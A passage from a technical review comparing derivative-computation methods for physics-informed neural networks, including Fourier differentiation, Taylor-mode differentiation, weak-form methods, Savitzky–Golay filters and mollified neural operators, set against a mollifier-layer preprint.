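Some networks don't take coordinates as inputs, so their outputs can't be differentiated with respect to them. The model in *Data-driven modeling of shock physics by physics-informed MeshGraphNets* (2026) takes the state of a material at one moment and predicts the next, so it uses finite differences on its grid. A mollifier layer could also work for this model, since it needs only a field of values.

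### Fourier differentiation

Differentiating a sine wave multiplies its height by its spatial frequency and shifts it by a quarter of a wavelength. Fourier differentiation splits the values on a grid into sine waves, applies both changes to each wave once for each order of the derivative, and adds the waves up.

*A Computational Comparison of Fourier Spectral Differentiation and Spatial Automatic Differentiation* (2026) tested Fourier differentiation in PINNs for two equations, Allen–Cahn (second-order) and Korteweg–de Vries (third-order). Training was 3.2 times as fast as with automatic differentiation for Allen–Cahn and 7.9 times as fast for Korteweg–de Vries. Peak memory fell from 0.91 GiB for Allen–Cahn and 2.06 GiB for Korteweg–de Vries to 0.285 GiB for both, so the higher-order equation no longer needed more memory. Each method had the lower error in three of the six paired runs.

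The method requires a regular grid and works best for fields that repeat at the edges. If the left edge of a plate is hotter than the right, the transform treats the difference as a sudden jump. Lin mentions a remedy that embeds the plate in a larger, periodic domain, which takes more computation and memory.

Fourier differentiation and a mollifier layer both multiply each wave in the raw output by the same power of its frequency. The mollifier layer also multiplies the wave by the fraction that the kernel lets through. Without this damping, Fourier differentiation magnifies the ripples in a poor fit as much as automatic differentiation does.

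### Carrying derivatives forward

Taylor-mode differentiation computes the derivatives along with the output. Each unit passes on its value, slope and second derivative instead of its value alone. In the network 3 tanh(2*x*), the input *x* = 0.5 starts with the three numbers 0.5, 1 and 0. The first layer doubles them to 1, 2 and 0. For *a* = tanh(*z*), the chain rule gives

$$a'=\tanh'(z)\,z',\qquad a''=\tanh''(z)\,(z')^2+\tanh'(z)\,z'',$$

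which produces 0.762, 0.840 and −2.56. The last layer multiplies by 3, giving the output 2.285, the slope 2.52 and the second derivative −7.68. These match the results of nested differentiation, but the computer never had to differentiate its own records of an earlier pass.

The computation needed for nested differentiation grows exponentially with the order of the derivative, while that for Taylor mode grows polynomially. *Collapsing Taylor Mode Automatic Differentiation* (2025) reduces Taylor mode's computation further for sums of derivatives such as the Laplacian. In the rule for *a*″, the second derivative *z*″ appears only once, multiplied by tanh′(*z*). Each unit can therefore pass on the sum of its second derivatives over all coordinates instead of each one separately. A Laplacian in two coordinates then takes four numbers per unit instead of five, and one in 50 coordinates takes 52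 instead of 101.

In practice, the speedups are smaller than the theory might suggest. Cao, Lu and Zhang (2026), in *Verified residual-specific explicit derivative kernels for physics-informed learning and discretized PDE adjoints*, timed 1,000 steps of PINN training on three equations. Taylor mode was 1.31 times as fast as nested differentiation on Burgers' equation, 1.47 times on fluid flow in a box and 1.76 times on the fourth-order Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. They also had an AI coding agent write code for exactly the derivatives each equation needs. This code was 2.28, 2.27 and 3.01 times as fast as nested differentiation, respectively, and used the least memory of the three methods.

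Cao and colleagues ran these tests with a compiler that merges and rearranges operations, which probably made the nested version faster too. The times also include the gradient for the weights, which every method has to compute.

Taylor mode would still need more memory than a mollifier layer to compute the DNA model's fourth-order term. One way to compute this term combines fourth derivatives along the two axes and the two diagonals. Each unit then carries 17 numbers, its value plus four derivatives in each of four directions, while a unit in a mollified network carries only its value. However, Taylor mode needs no grid and works at any point, including the edge of the domain.

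Taylor mode is exact, so it cannot improve a network's derivatives. The residuals from the tailored code agreed with those from nested differentiation to within one part in a million. Finite differences and Fourier differentiation also left accuracy about the same. So removing nested differentiation doesn't seem to make a PINN more accurate by itself. The tests were mostly on forward problems without noise, but they strengthen the case that the large accuracy gains in the preprint came from smoothing the output or from other differences between the networks.

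### Moving derivatives off the data

The weak form of an equation replaces a condition at every point with a set of averages. For a heated bar with constant diffusivity λ, the steady equation is λ*u*″ + *m* = 0. Multiply it by a smooth test function φ that is zero, along with its slope, at both ends of the bar. Integrating by parts twice moves both derivatives onto φ:

$$\lambda\int u\,\varphi''\,dx+\int m\,\varphi\,dx=0 .$$

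The formula contains the temperature but none of its derivatives. Take *u* = sin(π*x*) on a bar of length 1, with *m* = π² sin(π*x*) so that the true λ is 1, and add a measurement error of 0.01 cos(20π*x*). Differentiating the measurements twice and dividing gives a λ of 0.20 at the middle of the bar and −0.33 in a nearby trough of the error. With the test function φ = *x*²(1 − *x*)², the integrals give a λ of 1 to within about 0.02 per cent.

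Messenger and Bortz (2020), in *Weak SINDy for Partial Differential Equations*, use the weak form to discover an unknown equation from data. SINDy stands for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics. The user lists candidate terms, and the method looks for a few coefficients that explain the measurements. If ψ is a bump and the test functions are copies of it centred at different points, the integrals become convolutions:

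$$(\partial_t\psi)*u=\sum_j w_j\,(D_j\psi)*f_j(u) .$$

Here *D<sub>j</sub>* is the derivative in the *j*th candidate term, *f<sub>j</sub>* is a function such as *u* or *u*², and *w<sub>j</sub>* is the unknown coefficient. Each position of the bump gives one linear equation for the coefficients. The algorithm solves these equations by least squares while discarding small coefficients.

Weak SINDy and mollifier layers use the same identity, which replaces the derivative of a convolution by a convolution with the derivative of a bump. Weak SINDy applies it directly to measurements and solves for the coefficients without a neural network, whereas a mollifier layer applies it to a network's raw output *g*, which training adjusts.

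The methods also average different things, which matters for nonlinear terms. Weak SINDy averages the whole equation, so it can handle ∇²(*u*²) by squaring the measurements and convolving the result with ∇²ψ. For the same reason, a wide test function does not bias the result when the data are noise-free. Squaring the measurements first would be wrong in a mollifier layer, because there the equation applies to the smoothed field.

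The weak form suggests a better way to estimate the diffusivity without a network, which is to smooth both the heat supply and the second derivative with the same kernel before dividing the first by the second. For sin(2π*x*) and a quartic kernel of radius 0.2, smoothing reduces the second derivative by 11 per cent, so dividing the raw heat supply by the smoothed derivative gives a diffusivity of 1.12 instead of 1. Smoothing the heat supply also reduces it by 11 per cent, which brings the quotient back to 1. The reductions cancel exactly only if the diffusivity is constant.

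Messenger and Bortz recovered coefficients to nearly machine precision from clean data, and identified many standard equations even when the noise was nearly as large as the signal. They choose the width of the bump automatically from the frequencies in the data, whereas users of a mollifier layer must choose it themselves. With fast Fourier transforms, the work per data point grows only logarithmically with the grid size.

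He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *IDENT Review*, compare error bounds for finite differences and the weak form. With finite differences, the noise in a derivative of order *r* is proportional to 1/*h*<sup>*r*</sup>, where *h* is the grid spacing. They describe the weak-form bound as independent of the order, but it contains derivatives of the test function, which become larger at higher orders, especially for narrow test functions. The advantage of the weak form is that the noise does not grow as the grid becomes finer.

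*WGFINNs* (Park, Hashim and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a simple equation, an estimate based on successive noisy readings diverges as the time step shrinks. The weak-form estimate can stay accurate if the test function is wide enough, but can diverge if the test function becomes too narrow. The paper uses the weak form to train networks to learn from noisy recordings how a system evolves.

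However, the equation needs a suitable form. He and colleagues point out that integration by parts works best for terms that are derivatives of a power of *u*. The preprint's heat equation contains λ∇²*u* with a varying λ, so integration by parts would move the derivatives onto λ as well as the test function. In the full law of heat flow, one derivative can easily be moved onto the test function, but moving the other would again differentiate λ.

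The DNA model is better suited to the weak form because its λ multiplies φ<sub>e</sub>, which has no derivative on it. Write μ₀ for the part of the chemical potential without derivatives. Convolving the whole steady-state equation with a bump η then gives

$$\eta*(\lambda\phi_e)=\eta*\phi_h-\tfrac12(\nabla^2\eta)*\mu_0+\tfrac{\delta^2}{2}(\nabla^2\nabla^2\eta)*\phi_d .$$

The right-hand side can be computed from the volume fractions without differentiating the data. Dividing by η \* φ<sub>e</sub> gives a local average of λ, weighted by the amount of loosely packed DNA. For a dense image, this calculation takes four convolutions and no training, so it is a natural baseline for the preprint's hardest problem.

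### Fitting local polynomials

Bhartari and colleagues also compare their idea to Savitzky–Golay filters, which Abraham Savitzky and Marcel Golay introduced in 1964 for smoothing chemical measurements. Each filter fits a polynomial to the readings in a small window by least squares, takes the polynomial's derivative at the window's centre, and moves on to the next window.

On a regular grid, this too is a convolution with fixed weights. For a quadratic and a seven-point window, the weights for the second derivative are 5, 0, −3, −4, −3, 0 and 5, divided by 42*h*². They give exactly 0 for a constant field and 2 for *x*², whereas a seven-point mollifier with its formula evaluated at the grid points gave −46.4 for the constant field and −1.11 for *x*². In the example with noisy readings of sin(2π*x*), the filter reduces the noise in the second derivative from 245 to 22 and lowers the amplitude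 by only 0.3 per cent.

Local fits helped a method by He and colleagues recover the form of an equation from noisy data. The data came from *u<sub>t</sub>* = −*uu<sub>x</sub>*, with 8 per cent noise. Without smoothing, the method returned the wrong equation, *u<sub>t</sub>* = −0.59*u*². After fitting quadratics to moving averages of the data, it returned *u<sub>t</sub>* = −0.92*uu<sub>x</sub>*, which has the correct form but a coefficient 8 per cent too small.

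A table of Savitzky–Golay weights could replace the mollifier's table in the layer with no other change. Bhartari and colleagues prefer mollifiers to Gaussian filters and splines because mollifiers cover a limited region and have closed-form derivatives. Savitzky–Golay weights also cover a limited region, and they need computing only once, before training. However, the exponential bump goes to zero smoothly at the edge of its window, so it suppresses very fine ripples better than Savitzky–Golay weights do if the grid is fine enough to resolve the kernel.

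A kernel can also be smooth at its edge without the exponential. He and colleagues recommend test functions of the form (1 − *x*²/*R*²)<sup>*p*</sup>, and the preprint's quadratic and quartic kernels are the cases *p* = 1 and *p* = 2. Raising *p* to 4 would give a polynomial kernel that can supply a fourth derivative.

### Mollifiers that make automatic differentiation possible

Lin's mollified graph neural operator uses the same mathematics for the opposite purpose. A neural operator learns to solve a whole family of equations, such as the same equation on plates of many shapes. This one computes its output at a point *x* by adding up contributions from nearby points *y*:

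$$\mathcal G(v)(x)=\int w(x,y)\,\kappa(x,y)\,v(y)\,dy .$$

The function κ is a small neural network, *v* is a field from an earlier layer, and *w* is the bump that replaces the original design's sharp cutoff.

As in a mollifier layer, the derivative with respect to *x* moves inside the integral and acts on *w*κ. But κ changes throughout training, so automatic differentiation has to compute its derivatives, whereas those of the mollifier layer's fixed kernel can be tabulated in advance.

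On Burgers' equation, Lin's network had a relative error of 1.3 per cent when trained with automatic differentiation, 22.4 per cent with finite differences and 21.9 per cent with Fourier differentiation. Training with automatic differentiation was slower. The gap in error was smaller for an existing design without the mollified layer, which had errors of 12, 23 and 22 per cent respectively.

These results look inconsistent with those of Mikulski and Uhl, who found almost no difference on a version of the same equation. The likely reason is the step size. Mikulski and Uhl choose it separately, but Lin's finite differences depend on the spacing of the training grid, which can be too coarse for the steep fronts that Burgers' equation can produce. This explanation is not certain, because the networks and tasks also differ. A mollifier layer also depends on its grid, so it may have similar trouble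 with steep fronts.

Lin's treatment of edges is worth borrowing. The model extends the earlier field *v* beyond the domain by the radius of the bump, so every point has a complete neighbourhood and the derivatives are exact up to the boundary. Mikulski and Uhl describe another remedy, a 2022 method that uses automatic differentiation near complicated boundaries and finite differences elsewhere. A mollified PINN could do the same, with convolutions in place of the finite differences.

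### What is new, and what nobody has compared

Most of the techniques in mollifier layers were developed earlier. Murio and colleagues differentiated noisy data by mollification in the 1990s, and Weak SINDy convolved data with derivatives of bump functions in 2020. Other groups had also used fixed weights instead of nested differentiation to compute derivatives of a network's output. They used finite differences in 2022, and Cardona and Hecht used precomputed matrices based on polynomials in a 2023 paper. Bhartari and colleagues cite that paper when discussing how much computation nested differentiation requires, but leave it out of their review of alternatives.

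The closest precedent may be Weak-PDE-LEARN (Stephany and Earls, 2024). *Weak-PDE-Net* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a network that fits noisy data, with integrals over local regions replacing the network's derivatives. Weak-PDE-LEARN is meant to identify an unknown equation, whereas a mollified PINN is given the equation and estimates a parameter that may vary from place to place. The mollifier-layer preprint cites neither Weak-PDE-LEARN nor Weak SINDy.

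The new part seems to be where the mollifier is applied. A mollifier layer smooths the field, whereas the test function in weak-form methods averages the equation and leaves the field unchanged. Training compares this smoothed field with the data, and all its derivatives are computed from the same raw output. The preprint also applies this to spatially varying hidden parameters in a fourth-order equation. The combination is useful, but it is a smaller step than the preprint's review of earlier work suggests.

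Smoothing is also a problem in the newer weak-form methods. Li and colleagues warn that neural networks already tend to miss fine detail and that the integrals in the weak form obscure more of it. They give the network adjustable Gaussian features so that it can learn both broad and sharp patterns. The preprint's networks have only low, fixed frequencies as extra inputs, so a similar change might help them.

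The existing comparisons are not enough to rank the mollifier layer against its alternatives. Mikulski and Uhl, Cao and colleagues, Lin, and the Fourier paper all include automatic differentiation but no mollifier layer. Their speedups were measured with different equations, networks, software and graphics cards, so a factor of 7.9 in one paper against 1.76 in another is weak evidence of which method is faster on a given problem.

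A simple, fair test would keep the preprint's network, grid and data and change only the table of weights, using finite differences, a Savitzky–Golay filter and the exponential bump in turn. The time and memory should be nearly identical, so any difference in the inferred parameter would come from the choice of kernel. Adding measurement noise and the weak-form calculation without a network would make the test more informative.

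A web search turned up no public repository for the team's code. Anyone who reimplements the layer from the preprint has to decide how to turn the kernel formulas into weights and how to estimate λ, and either choice could change the results.
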